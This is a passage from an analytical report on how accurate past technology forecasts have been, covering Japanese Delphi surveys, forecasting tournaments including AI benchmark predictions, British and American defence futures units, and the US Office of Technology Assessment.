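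The assessors sort topics into fully realised, partly realised and not realised. A topic counts as partly realised if some of its contents have come about, or if it has come about from some points of view but not all. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* compares the first five surveys about twenty years after each one:

| Survey | Year of check | Realised | Partly realised | Not realised | Realised at least partly |
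|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 64% |
| 2nd | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 84% |
| 3rd | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 71% |
| 4th | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 71% |
| 5th | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 68% |

The success rate of the Japanese surveys depends on whether "partly realised" topics count as successes. If they do, about two-thirds of the fifth survey's topics came true, much the same as for the first. Counting only fully realised topics, the rate fell from more than one in four in the first survey to one in ten in the fifth. The usual figure of about 70% for the Japanese surveys includes the partly realised topics.

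Some of these partial successes are generous. In the fifth survey, the experts expected AI "that mimics the thought process in the brain" in 2017 and space tourism around the earth in 2016. The assessors judged both partly realised by the end of 2009. There is a case for both marks, but it is hard to see what the assessors would have counted as no progress.

The fall in full successes may reflect harder topics rather than worse forecasting by Japanese experts. The Institute for Future Engineering found that later surveys had more topics about widespread use, which depends on social conditions and is hard to judge, so assessors often settled for "partly". The share of topics that experts expected to see soon, which are easier to forecast, also fell from 24% in the first survey to under 2% in the fifth. The fifth survey's few full successes were on topics that the experts had rated as highly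 important, whereas many of the most important topics in the first survey had failed.

The bigger problem is that the assessors did not compare the predicted years with the actual ones, because it can be difficult to say exactly when a technology arrived. A development that experts expected in 1985 but that arrived in 1989 counts as a full success in the first survey's check, although four years could matter a great deal to a ministry planning a law. The 70% figure is therefore some evidence that the experts chose plausible topics, but it provides little information about lead time.

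Yokoo's examples show errors in both directions. Experts in the second survey expected a way to prevent cancer from spreading by 1993. The forecast date moved to around the turn of the century in the third survey and to 2007 or 2011 in the fifth, depending on the panel. In the ninth survey, in 2009, experts expected general clinical use by 2032. Some developments also came earlier than expected. In the fifth survey, experts placed 46 life-science topics after 2010, but assessors judged that 29 had come about, at least partly, by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two of the distant topics arrived early.

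The surveys were better at predicting what people would want than which technology would provide it. In 1971, experts expected a worldwide network for booking transport and hotels by 1980. None of them used the word "internet", but the idea is recognisable. In 1992, they expected an international network of digital telephone lines (ISDN) to cover almost every country by 2004. Assessors marked this forecast as not realised because another technology had overtaken ISDN.

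The most recent check, the Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022), covers 1,596 topics from the surveys of the 1990s. Most came from the seventh survey, 384 appeared only in the sixth, and 147 came from the fifth and had still not come about at the previous check. This time the researchers first looked for evidence such as press releases and news reports, then put uncertain cases to a network of experts and settled the rest in meetings and interviews. That makes the judgements easier to defend, although a press release is better evidence that a product exists than that many people use it.

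The share of topics at least partly realised was again about 70%. The report's summary does not separate fully from partly realised topics. This is a serious omission, because if the proportions resembled those for the fifth survey, most of that 70% would be only partly realised. The figure also mixes topics of different ages, some of which had already failed one check, so it can't show whether experts forecast better or worse in the 1990s than before.

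### Are the best-informed experts too optimistic?

Britain copied the Delphi method in the mid-1990s for its Technology Foresight programme. Felix Brandes (2009), in *The UK technology foresight programme*, compared the experts' estimates with later events and found that the experts were too optimistic about how soon developments would arrive. This fits the cancer example but not the Japanese life-science topics that arrived early.

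The Austrian economist Gunther Tichy reported in *The over-optimism among experts in assessment and foresight* (2004) that people who rated themselves as top experts on a topic in Austria's Delphi survey tended to be more optimistic about it than people who knew less. He argued that specialists rely on inside knowledge of what is technically possible and underestimate how hard it is to bring a technology to market and get people to use it. He therefore favoured panels that mix different kinds and degrees of expertise.

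However, a gap between two groups doesn't show which of them is right. The optimists may be closer to the truth in a field that is moving unusually fast, as they were on AI in a later tournament.

### The intelligence agencies' tournament

Checks of old Delphi surveys also can't show which part of the procedure helped, because every participant goes through all of it. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded a proper experiment between 2011 and 2015. Five university-based teams competed to produce the most accurate probabilities for hundreds of questions about world affairs, such as whether a given leader would leave office by a given date. Forecasters could update their answers until a question closed.

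The scoring rewarded people for being right early. The Brier score, as explained above, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, and the tournament averaged it over the days that a question was open. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days and the event then happens. A forecaster says 40% for the first 60 days and 80% for the remaining 40. The daily score is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 at first and (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 later, so the average is

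(60 × 0.36 + 40 × 0.04) / 100 = 0.232

Someone who said 80% from the start would score 0.04. (The tournament used a version that adds up the errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles both numbers but leaves the ranking unchanged.)

The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won the tournament. Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014). Without random assignment, keen forecasters might have signed up for the training and made it look more effective than it was.

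Training in probability made forecasts more accurate. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for common biases. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over the four years. The gain was modest, but the training took only about an hour. Working in teams also helped, since members could share information and question one another's reasoning. After the first year, the researchers put the most accurate 2% of forecasters, the "superforecasters", into teams of their own. They continued to do well, whereas their scores should have fallen back towards the average if their first-year results had been mostly luck.

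The project gained still more by combining forecasts. Part of this gain is simple arithmetic. Suppose three people give 50%, 70% and 90% to an event that then happens. Their Brier scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, an average of 0.117. Their average forecast, 70%, scores 0.09. For any set of forecasts,

average individual score = score of the average forecast + variance of the forecasts

so the average forecast can never do worse than the typical member of the group. The more people disagree, the more there is to gain from averaging. A Delphi survey removes some of that disagreement before anyone takes the median.

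The researchers also gave more weight to people with better records and pushed the combined forecast away from 50%. If several people have each arrived at 70% from different evidence, someone who had all of it would probably be more confident than any of them. Squaring the odds, for example, turns 70% into about 84%. This improves the score from 0.09 to about 0.02 if the event happens, but worsens it from 0.49 to about 0.71 if it doesn't. The adjustment is worth making only if the forecasters have different information.

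This is the best evidence for any forecasting method, but it covers a narrow kind of forecast. Most of the questions closed within a year, and officials wrote them all in advance. Horizon scanners work ten or twenty years ahead and are expected to identify the questions themselves. Forecasts collected for defence planners extend further ahead and provide a harder test.

### Tournament forecasts of AI

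From June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament rewarded its 169 participants for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. They included superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics. By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions.

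Both groups badly underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four tests:

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
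| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A forecaster who gave the olympiad result 2.3% would have a Brier score of (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 on that question, where the worst possible score is 1. A forecast of 8.6% would score 0.84, which is only slightly better. Four questions are too few to establish anyone's general skill, especially since all four answers resulted from the same surge in language models. But the errors were all in the same direction, so averaging the forecasts can't cancel them out.

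Forecasters erred in the opposite direction on climate technology, overestimating progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected companies to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, and experts expected 600,000, but companies captured about 10,000.

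These results complicate Tichy's point. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. A ministry therefore can't correct for expert optimism by shifting every forecast by a few years unless it already knows what kind of technology it is dealing with.

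Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have placed them around the 3rd percentile of the participants. However, individual participants failed to beat two rules that require no knowledge of the subject, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

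The institute explains that many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule can't have done well on the AI benchmarks. Even so, a public body that commissions expert forecasts should compare them with a trend line, which costs almost nothing. The Government Office for Science warns that past trends become unreliable, but its warning applies to longer periods than the three years in this test.

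Forecasters' accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the rest, so a good record over three years is not much of a guide for governments deciding whose warnings about 2050 deserve attention.

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other experts and the public on AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. Surveying this often can show how quickly opinion responds to events. In June 2026 the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported on the first repeat of a question from the original wave, which took place in the summer of 2025. Repeating a question can show whether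 people changed their minds within a year, but not who was right about AI's long-term effects.

Some of the panel's other questions will be easier to score. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025. One question was how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Mathematicians can check a proof, so the answer should be clearer than for a question about AI's overall effect on society. But people could still disagree about what counts as "substantially help", much as they could about "partly realised" in Japan.

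Short summaries of these surveys can mislead. In February 2026 the institute published the panel's views on when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes the summary of those views, arguing that "bullish" was the wrong word and that the full report was more nuanced. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but a median on its own can hide a wide range of views.

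### Questions that nobody asked

A score covers only the questions forecasters were asked. The 2022 forecasts about the olympiad could be marked wrong because somebody had asked about it, but nobody had asked conservationists about biofuels before 2006, so there was no forecast to mark. To find such misses, an evaluator would have to list the developments that turned out to matter and check whether earlier scans had mentioned them.

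Slow changes in institutions are especially easy for a scan to leave out, sometimes because of its own rules. Six of the 96 issues submitted to the 2026 conservation scan concerned cuts and shifts in government funding. Sutherland and colleagues excluded them because they were already happening and widely discussed. The group also normally drops issues that more than 55% of participants have heard of. These rules suit a scan meant to find new things, but a regulator's loss of a few engineers every year would never qualify. The loss would seem too small to mention at first, and by the time it was serious, everyone would know about it.

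Delphi surveys have a different bias. The Japanese topics that Yokoo lists describe things that people will develop, establish or start to use. A few concern institutions, including one in the fifth survey about a standard for releasing genetically modified organisms to clean up the environment. Experts expected the standard by 2006, but assessors marked it as not realised and gave social problems as the reason. Even this topic is about creating a safeguard, and a survey that asks only when things will be achieved gives experts no way to say that they expect an existing safeguard to stop working.

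Tournament organisers could ask about such losses, but they need questions with definite answers. The institute's panel has asked about company valuations, hiring and the building of data centres, all of which can be counted, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The 2022 tournament handled a vaguer idea by naming a judge. One question, due to resolve in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Naming a judge gives the question a definite answer, but forecasters then have to predict partly what the judge will say.

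The same device could work for a decline in oversight if several judges gave ratings every year. A single check after twenty years, on the Japanese model, would be much less useful. Suppose experts predict in 2026 that human review of benefit decisions will become a formality, and assessors return to the question in 2046. The assessors could call the prediction "partly realised" whether officials had stopped reading the files in one office in ten or in nine out of ten.

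## Defence futures units and their forecasts checked

Armed forces have reason to look further ahead than forecasting tournaments do. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Strategic Trends* (2007), weapons can take more than 15 years to design and buy, and may then stay in service for another 20 to 30. A ministry that orders a warship today has to guess what the 2050s will be like. Defence departments therefore run some of the longest-running futures units in government, and some of their forecasts are now old enough to check.

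### From 22 trends to five future worlds

In its 1998 Strategic Defence Review, the British government called for a defence unit to study the long term. The Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the Ministry of Defence's in-house think tank, published its first trends report in 2003. The seventh edition, *Global Strategic Trends* (2024), looks ahead to 2055. It does not represent official policy, which gives its writers some freedom.

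The centre's futures team began by dividing the world into nine regions and five "shared spaces", such as the Arctic and cyberspace, and assigning researchers to each region and theme. They collected statistics, ran workshops and surveys, met people in 40 countries in person or online, and produced more than 60 research papers. The team included officers and officials from Australia, Brazil, Finland, Germany and Sweden, which should have made the result less narrowly British. The team also tried large language models, though people always checked the output.

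The team identified trends, meaning discernible patterns of change, in this material and compared them across regions. It arrived at 22, including "The average age of the world population will increase" and the trend that societies and economies will increasingly depend on automation and AI. The team grouped the trends under six drivers of change: competition between powers, population, climate and environment, technology, economic and energy transition, and inequality and pressure on governance.

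The team then charted each trend by its likely impact on global security and how uncertain it seemed. These ratings were subjective and drew on the team's research and a network of outside specialists. A second chart shows which trends influence which others. Twenty-two trends make 231 pairs, and almost all of them are connected in some way, so the chart includes only the medium and strong links. The team mapped these links because a trend with little direct effect may still matter a great deal by driving several others.

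Extending trends produces only one future. To describe others, the team used a grid that the ministry had devised for the previous edition:

| | Mostly cooperation | Mostly competition |
|---|---|---|
| States hold most of the power | Multilateralism | Multipolarity |
| Power has spread beyond states | Network of actors | Fragmentation |

Real history would mix these four worlds and move between them, so the team wrote five "pathways" through the grid. In the first, threats such as climate change and a new pandemic push states into cooperating again. In the second, the present system survives under American leadership. In the third, China leads a new order. The fourth ends in a major war and a retreat from global trade. In the fifth, a long series of small crises weakens governments until companies, cities and criminal groups take over some of their work.

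Each pathway comes with "watchpoints and indicators" that would suggest the world is moving along it. Some are easy to check, such as whether the renminbi becomes the leading global currency, but others, such as regional organisations becoming "increasingly ineffective", are too vague for people to agree on whether they have happened. None has a date, and few have a threshold.

The pathways don't have probabilities either. The Ministry of Defence used probabilities in 2007 but dropped them in *Global Strategic Trends* (2014), which described them as potentially "misleading and simplistic" over a thirty-year period. The 22 trends are still forecasts without probabilities, and nearly all of them use the word "will", even though the seventh edition starts from the premise that predicting the future is impossible.

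There is better evidence that people use the Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* reports than that the reports change decisions. The ministry lists the national security strategies, defence reviews and risk assessments that the series has informed. The sixth edition, published in 2018, quotes a parliamentary briefing that called the series one of the main contributions to Britain's 2015 strategy. Most futures units can't point to that much, but it doesn't identify a decision that ministers would have made differently without the reports.

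### Earlier editions compared with events

The 2007 edition is the easiest to score because it defines its probability terms. "Will" means a probability above 95%, "likely" above 60%, "may" above 10% and "unlikely" below 10%.

One defence forecast was that AI and robotics were "likely" to make it possible to apply lethal force without human intervention by the mid-2030s. This was possible by 2021, when a UN panel of experts described drones in Libya programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. Even at 60%, the lowest probability that "likely" allowed, the forecast would have a respectable Brier score of 0.16. However, it was not very bold, because Israel had already built a drone that could find and attack radars by itself.

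The same edition rated the replication of "genuine intelligence" before 2035 as "possible". AI has advanced enormously since then, but nobody can score the forecast properly because the edition did not say what would count as genuine, and "possible" covered any probability from just over 10% to about 60%.

In 2014 the ministry thought that by 2045 a virtual telephone operator would probably be indistinguishable from a human one. In 2018 Google demonstrated a system that rang a hair salon and a restaurant to make bookings, and the people who answered did not seem to notice that they were talking to a machine. Companies now sell voice agents that can hold much longer conversations. The ministry was right about what would happen, but its date was about twenty years too late. An official relying on that date would have thought there was plenty of time to draft a law requiring such machines to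 identify themselves.

The 2014 edition also reported that "some experts" expected robots to begin replacing infantry in some advanced armies within ten years. Armies in developed countries had not done this on any scale by 2024, although Ukrainian forces carried out an assault that December using only drones and ground robots. The forecast is also hard to assess because the ministry took it from a 2009 publication by the defence writer P. W. Singer, so it isn't clear whether the ten years ended in 2019 or 2024. The ministry also attributed the view to unnamed experts, so it had not quite made a forecast of its own.

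The forecasts about law have held up well. In 2014 the ministry thought it highly likely that legislation would fail to keep up with technology, and unlikely that countries would reach global agreement on the use of military robots. The European Union had to rework its draft AI law after ChatGPT appeared, and governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade without agreeing on binding rules. *The DCDC Global Strategic Trends Programme 2007-2036* (2008) quotes a passage from the 2007 edition predicting that states and companies competing for advantage would reinforce a "regulatory vacuum". The warning was perceptive, but it gave no date or measure, so almost any later delay would seem to confirm it.

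The worst miss was about a rival's intentions. In 2007 the ministry rated Russia "unlikely" to threaten its Western neighbours with direct military force. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. At 10%, the highest probability that "unlikely" allowed, the forecast's Brier score would be 0.81. The ministry might have used the capitalised "Western" to mean members of NATO, but that distinction would have reassured few readers in 2007.

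These examples are too few, and too easily chosen for effect, to show how accurate the series is. A proper check is feasible, because the 2007 edition alone contains over 500 trend-based outcomes. Assessors could draw a random sample and see whether more than 60% of the "likely" ones had come about. The ministry does not appear to have published such a check. It reviewed the earlier editions before starting the 2018 one, but did so to find gaps, inconsistencies and subjects for further research. Its account of that review includes no count of correct and incorrect forecasts.

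### Net assessment at the Pentagon

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment concentrated on one rival at a time. Andrew Marshall, an economist by training, ran the small office from 1973 until 2015. Intelligence agencies studied foreign forces and the armed services studied their own, but few people compared the two in any depth. The "net" in the office's name refers to that comparison.

An assessment began with a particular contest, such as NATO against the Warsaw Pact in central Europe. The analysts compared the two sides' forces as they would meet in war. They counted tanks but also considered training, supply, geography and command, which could matter more. They traced how the balance had shifted over the previous decade or two and where it was heading. They also looked for asymmetries, meaning differences in how the two sides fought, spent and organised themselves.

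The analysts next tried to reconstruct the Soviet Union's own calculations, even where they thought these were wrong, because a Soviet leader would rely on them when deciding whether to attack. The finished assessment set out the main uncertainties and identified the problems and opportunities that deserved the Secretary of Defense's attention. The office usually left others to work out what to do about them.

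Bombers are the standard example of how this could change a conclusion. The Soviet Union had enormous borders and feared attack from the air, so it spent heavily on radars, fighters and missiles to guard them. It could not spend that money on weapons for attacking NATO. On this reasoning American bombers were useful even if they never took off, though they might have seemed a poor investment to anyone who asked only how many would get through Soviet defences.

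The office's reputation for foresight rests mainly on its work on precision weapons. In the early 1980s Soviet officers, notably Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, argued that sensors, computers and accurate long-range missiles would transform conventional war. Marshall took the idea more seriously than most people in Washington did. Andrew Krepinevich, a member of his staff, developed it in a 1992 report, arguing that the new weapons would have their full effect only if armies also changed how they organised and fought. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, call the report's technological predictions "insightful and prescient".

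The office deserves only part of the credit. The idea was Soviet in origin, American engineers had been working on such weapons since the 1970s, and television audiences had watched guided bombs hit buildings in Baghdad a year before the report. Marshall's contribution was probably to recognise the importance of something others had already seen or built, which is a useful skill but different from prediction. Insurgency largely decided the later wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and precision weapons helped much less against it than enthusiasts had hoped.

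Krepinevich's report also gave no time horizon, so Kott and Perconti left it out of their study. As a result, nobody can score the office's most famous forecast. Most of the office's other assessments were secret, so outsiders know mainly about the ones its admirers chose to describe.

### Two American programmes interrupted

On 13 March 2025 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, ordered the Pentagon to close the Office of Net Assessment and move its staff to other posts. He also asked for a plan to rebuild the office in line with the department's priorities, so the department did not formally give up the function. Senator Charles Grassley had complained for years that the office spent money on outside research with little connection to net assessment. The complaint had some merit, but Marshall's office was valuable partly because it could study things that the current leadership did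 not consider a priority, which would be harder for an office built around the department's priorities.

The US intelligence agencies' main public foresight series has stopped too. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, published *Global Trends* every four years, and the series goes back to 1997. *Global Trends 2040*, published in 2021, describes structural forces such as demographics and technology, then how people and states respond to them, and finally five scenarios. The next edition was due around the start of 2025. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced the closure of the group that wrote the series. Her office accused the group of breaking analytical standards in its draft to promote a political agenda. In May 2026 ODNI's website still listed the 2021 report as the "Current edition".

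The closures make it harder to check past forecasts as well as to warn of future risks. A long series lets evaluators compare editions and see which judgements changed, when and why. When a unit closes, the people who know what an old forecast meant, or which warnings the editors cut, move to other work. Foresight units are also fairly easy to close, since the harm from a missing warning takes years to appear and may never be traceable to the closure.

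### The large retrospective checks

Outside researchers have done more than the futures units themselves to score technology forecasts. The largest effort is a 2012 study by the Tauri Group, an American consultancy. Its analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from about 300 documents and verified the outcomes of 1,055. Carie Mullins, who led the work, also co-wrote a 2013 paper with Fye and others on what makes technology forecasts accurate. They found that quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, did better than qualitative ones, such as asking experts.

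As Kott and Perconti report, Fye and her colleagues counted about 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead as successful, but only 14% of those for eleven years or more. To succeed, a forecast had to be within 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted event. A forecast made in 2000 for 2010 counted as correct if the event happened between 2007 and 2013. The long-range forecasts did much worse even though this rule gave them more room, allowing a twenty-year forecast to be wrong by six years in either direction.

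Kott and Perconti, both senior figures at the US Army Research Laboratory, reached a far more positive conclusion. They searched for publications from 1990 to 2000 that described the military technology of 2020, and chose five: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, the findings of an army study group, and a thriller by an intelligence officer. From these they took 81 statements, such as "A tank munition will be laser-guided".

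Ten senior army scientists marked the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). Each judged only the subjects they knew, so every statement received between four and ten marks. A technology counted as available if someone anywhere in the world had put it through final tests, offered it for sale or used it, even experimentally. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti went with the prevailing view and gave extra weight to the best-informed assessors. The average mark was 0.76, but it varied a great deal by type of technology:

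| Type of technology | Average mark |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and aircraft | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in sight | 0.50 |

The first three types, which deal mainly with information, averaged 0.87, and the other four averaged 0.65. Counting a mark of 0.5 or more as a success, the forecasters were right on 36 of 38 statements about information and 30 of 43 about physical technologies. If the two groups were really equally predictable, a gap that large would appear by chance less than once in 200 tries. (The calculation treats the statements as independent, although several concern closely related drones and missiles.)

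An earlier study by Richard Albright found the same pattern. Of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000, about 80% of those on computers and communications were correct, compared with fewer than half of those in other fields. Albright argued that forecasters could follow a steady trend in computing, because its power was already rising and its cost already falling in 1967. There was no comparable trend in armour or engines.

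O'Hanlon also forecast what would not happen. His book, published in 2000, accepted that computing would advance quickly but doubted that vehicles, engines and weapons would change nearly as fast. He predicted, for example, that armies would not have laser weapons on ground vehicles or aircraft by 2020, whereas the thriller and the magazine article both described aircraft armed with lasers. Such forecasts are valuable to a ministry because it can waste a great deal of money on weapons that never work. In 2018 O'Hanlon reviewed his own record and concluded that his forecasts had largely held up. That fits the army scientists' results for computing and for physical technologies, but he was judging his own forecasts and could choose the most favourable reading of each.

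### Why one study found 14% and another 76%

Much of the gap between Fye's 14% and Kott and Perconti's 0.76 comes from different scoring rules. Fye and her colleagues asked whether an event happened close to the predicted year. Kott and Perconti asked whether a technology existed by 2020, so they did not penalise a forecast if the technology had arrived in 2003. Under their rule, the ministry's forecast of a lifelike telephone operator by 2045 would get full credit however early the technology arrived. Part of the Japanese Delphi surveys' high success rate comes from the same leniency.

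Some forecasts also describe things that were already true or nearly so. One of the 81 statements, from the 1996 think-tank report, is "A cruise missile will be stealthy", but the US Air Force had put a stealthy cruise missile into service several years earlier. Kott and Perconti did not compare the forecasters with a simple rule that every technology then in development would work by 2020. That rule might have scored quite well.

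A smaller study that they cite shows why success rates should be compared with chance. In 1981 researchers listed 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would occur and nine would not. By 2011, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had proved right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about one time in twenty.

The choice of forecasts affects the results too. Kott and Perconti dropped publications that were vague about dates or details, then individual statements that were too vague, too sensitive to judge from public sources, or outside their expertise in land warfare. They also removed caveats, so a claim that something was possible if research went well became a claim that it would be available by 2020. Their reasons were sensible, because assessors can't score a sentence like "growing role of information". But the remaining forecasts were mostly about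 particular machines, so their score can't be extended to the rest of the reports they came from.

In the Tauri collection, 1,055 forecasts have a verified outcome and 1,224 do not, so the overall success rate could depend heavily on the unverified ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of the verified forecasts (422) came true. The success rate for the whole collection would then be 19% if none of the unverified forecasts came true and 72% if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but specific forecasts are easier both to verify and to get wrong, so there is no reason to assume that the two groups were equally accurate.

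These scores, like those for scans and tournaments, leave out whatever nobody predicted. A forecaster who lists ten new weapons, eight of which appear, scores 80% even if an army also faces twenty that were not on the list. Kott and Perconti accept that this may be the most profound limitation of their work, and warn that missing a critical technology could leave a country open to a catastrophic surprise.

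Another reported figure, 89%, is the share of statements that pointed to areas where research had advanced and was still active. This measure is too generous to be much use. A weapon that still doesn't work after thirty years can count as a success as long as someone is paying to develop it, and armies may be paying partly because forecasters told them to.

### Rivals, weapons and a state's own safeguards

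Defence units are good at noticing what rivals build and buy, and the retrospective checks suggest they can identify many military technologies decades ahead, particularly in computing and sensing. They have also thought about AI for longer than most of government. The ministry was writing about machines that kill without human intervention in 2007, when few civilian departments had any reason to discuss AI.

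However, their focus affects how they describe safeguards. In one future in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Global Futures Report*, some competitors "exploit ethical asymmetries" to weaken treaties and international norms. The British ministry similarly observed in 2007 that countries with fewer legal and ethical controls on technology could gain an advantage over those with more. Both may be right, but an analyst who thinks this way sees a safeguard mainly as a constraint that a rival does not face, and is more likely to ask whether the country can keep it and still compete than whether it still works.

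The ministry also tends to assume that Western safeguards will last. In 2014 it expected Western countries to keep humans in military decision-making for ethical reasons, while others might accept less accountability in exchange for speed. It did not consider what those humans would do. An officer with twenty seconds to approve each target the software proposes would be in much the same position as the benefits official with 300 drafts a day, and a scan of policies, weapons and budgets would not reveal the problem.

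In 2007 the ministry warned that reliance on AI would create weaknesses for criminals, terrorists and other opponents to exploit. It expected the danger to come from outside, but reliance on AI can also be dangerous without an opponent, when officials gradually stop checking the machine's work.

Recent reports do look briefly at domestic institutions. NATO's *Science and Technology Trends 2025–2045* lists "Fragmenting Public Trust" as one of six large trends, alongside others such as a race for superiority in AI and quantum technology. In its seventh edition, the British ministry observes that the institutions that provide checks and balances are under pressure in many countries and becoming more politicised. It also expects that regulators may struggle to keep up with AI. In its fifth pathway, governments slowly lose control, and one of the watchpoints is a network of companies taking the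 lead in regulating technology. These warnings are relevant, but they concern whole countries and decades, so a minister could not use them to judge whether a particular regulator could still inspect a particular system.

Net assessment may be the more promising method, because it compares two sides that are both changing. An analyst could compare a regulator with the companies it supervises by asking how many engineers each employs, how long an inspection takes and how often the systems change. If a regulator takes six months to test a system that its developer updates every month, the results will be several versions out of date. A regulator whose staff and budget grew every year could still be falling behind, and only the comparison would show it.

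## The case record of the US Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) because it had fallen behind the agencies it supervised in technical expertise. In the 1960s its members were voting on supersonic airliners, missile defences and a large space programme, and the only experts they heard from were often the scientists who had designed a project and would spend the money. Charles Mosher, a Republican congressman, complained in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the executive agencies.

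The office worked from 1974 to 1995. Its main job was technology assessment, but Congress also asked it for early warning.

### What Congress asked for in 1972

In the Technology Assessment Act of 1972, Congress told the office to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. The office also had to compare different ways of reaching the same goal and point out where more research was needed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. (The service is Congress's own research department.)

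Emilio Daddario, the congressman who first proposed the office, wanted it to watch for harmful side effects of technology, especially on the environment. Many of his colleagues cared more about having their own experts to check what the President's experts told them. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, argues that this wish for independent advice got the bill through Congress and then limited what the office could do.

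Some witnesses doubted that technology assessment was possible. Larry Ruff, an economist, told Daddario's subcommittee that human societies were too complex for any committee to work out a technology's effects, even its past ones. Collingridge made a similar point about prediction ten years later. Critics in industry feared that assessment would turn into regulation, and nicknamed the idea "technology harassment".

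The bill's sponsors also had to reassure members of Congress who guarded their own powers. The original version let the President appoint four members of the governing board. Representative Jack Brooks of Texas calculated that the President would in effect control seven votes to Congress's four, and persuaded the House to remove the board members from outside Congress. The final board had six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party.

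### How the office made an assessment

An assessment normally began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee. The law also let the board or the director start one, but committees chose almost all of the office's work. To keep requests from becoming too partisan, the office required the committee's senior minority member to agree to them, according to The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*.

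Staff then defined the question, consulted other interested committees and wrote a proposal. If the board approved, a team of perhaps two to six analysts began work. They recruited an advisory panel of technical experts and people with a stake in the outcome. The panel for a study of drug prices, for example, included economists, activists and drug company officials.

The panel helped refine the question and criticised drafts, but its members did not have to agree. Peter Blair, one of the office's assistant directors, explained in *Technology Assessment* (1994) that Congress probably wouldn't have asked for the study if a consensus had been possible. The analysts read the technical literature, ran workshops and hired contractors for particular tasks. Up to a hundred outsiders might review a draft.

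Finally, the board voted on whether to release the report. A vote in favour meant only that the office had followed its procedure and considered the relevant interests. One board member voted to release a controversial study of the textile industry, then issued a press release the next day attacking some of its options.

The finished report set out options and their likely consequences, usually without recommending any of them, and left the choice to the committee.

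In 1994 the office had 143 permanent staff, and more than 200 people including temporary staff. It drew on perhaps 2,000 outside experts a year. A full assessment typically took 18 to 24 months and had direct costs of about $500,000. Over its lifetime the office issued about 750 products, counting background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments.

### Surveillance law in 1985

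In October 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment published *Electronic Surveillance and Civil Liberties*, a study of whether privacy law had kept up with surveillance technology. The federal wiretapping law dated from 1968 and mainly protected spoken conversations. The study's foreword listed electronic mail, cellular and cordless telephones, and miniature cameras among the technologies that had "outstripped the existing statutory framework".

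A year later Congress passed the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which extended the wiretapping law to electronic mail and cellular calls. This looks like an ideal result for a foresight body, since the office identified a gap in the law and Congress closed much of it.

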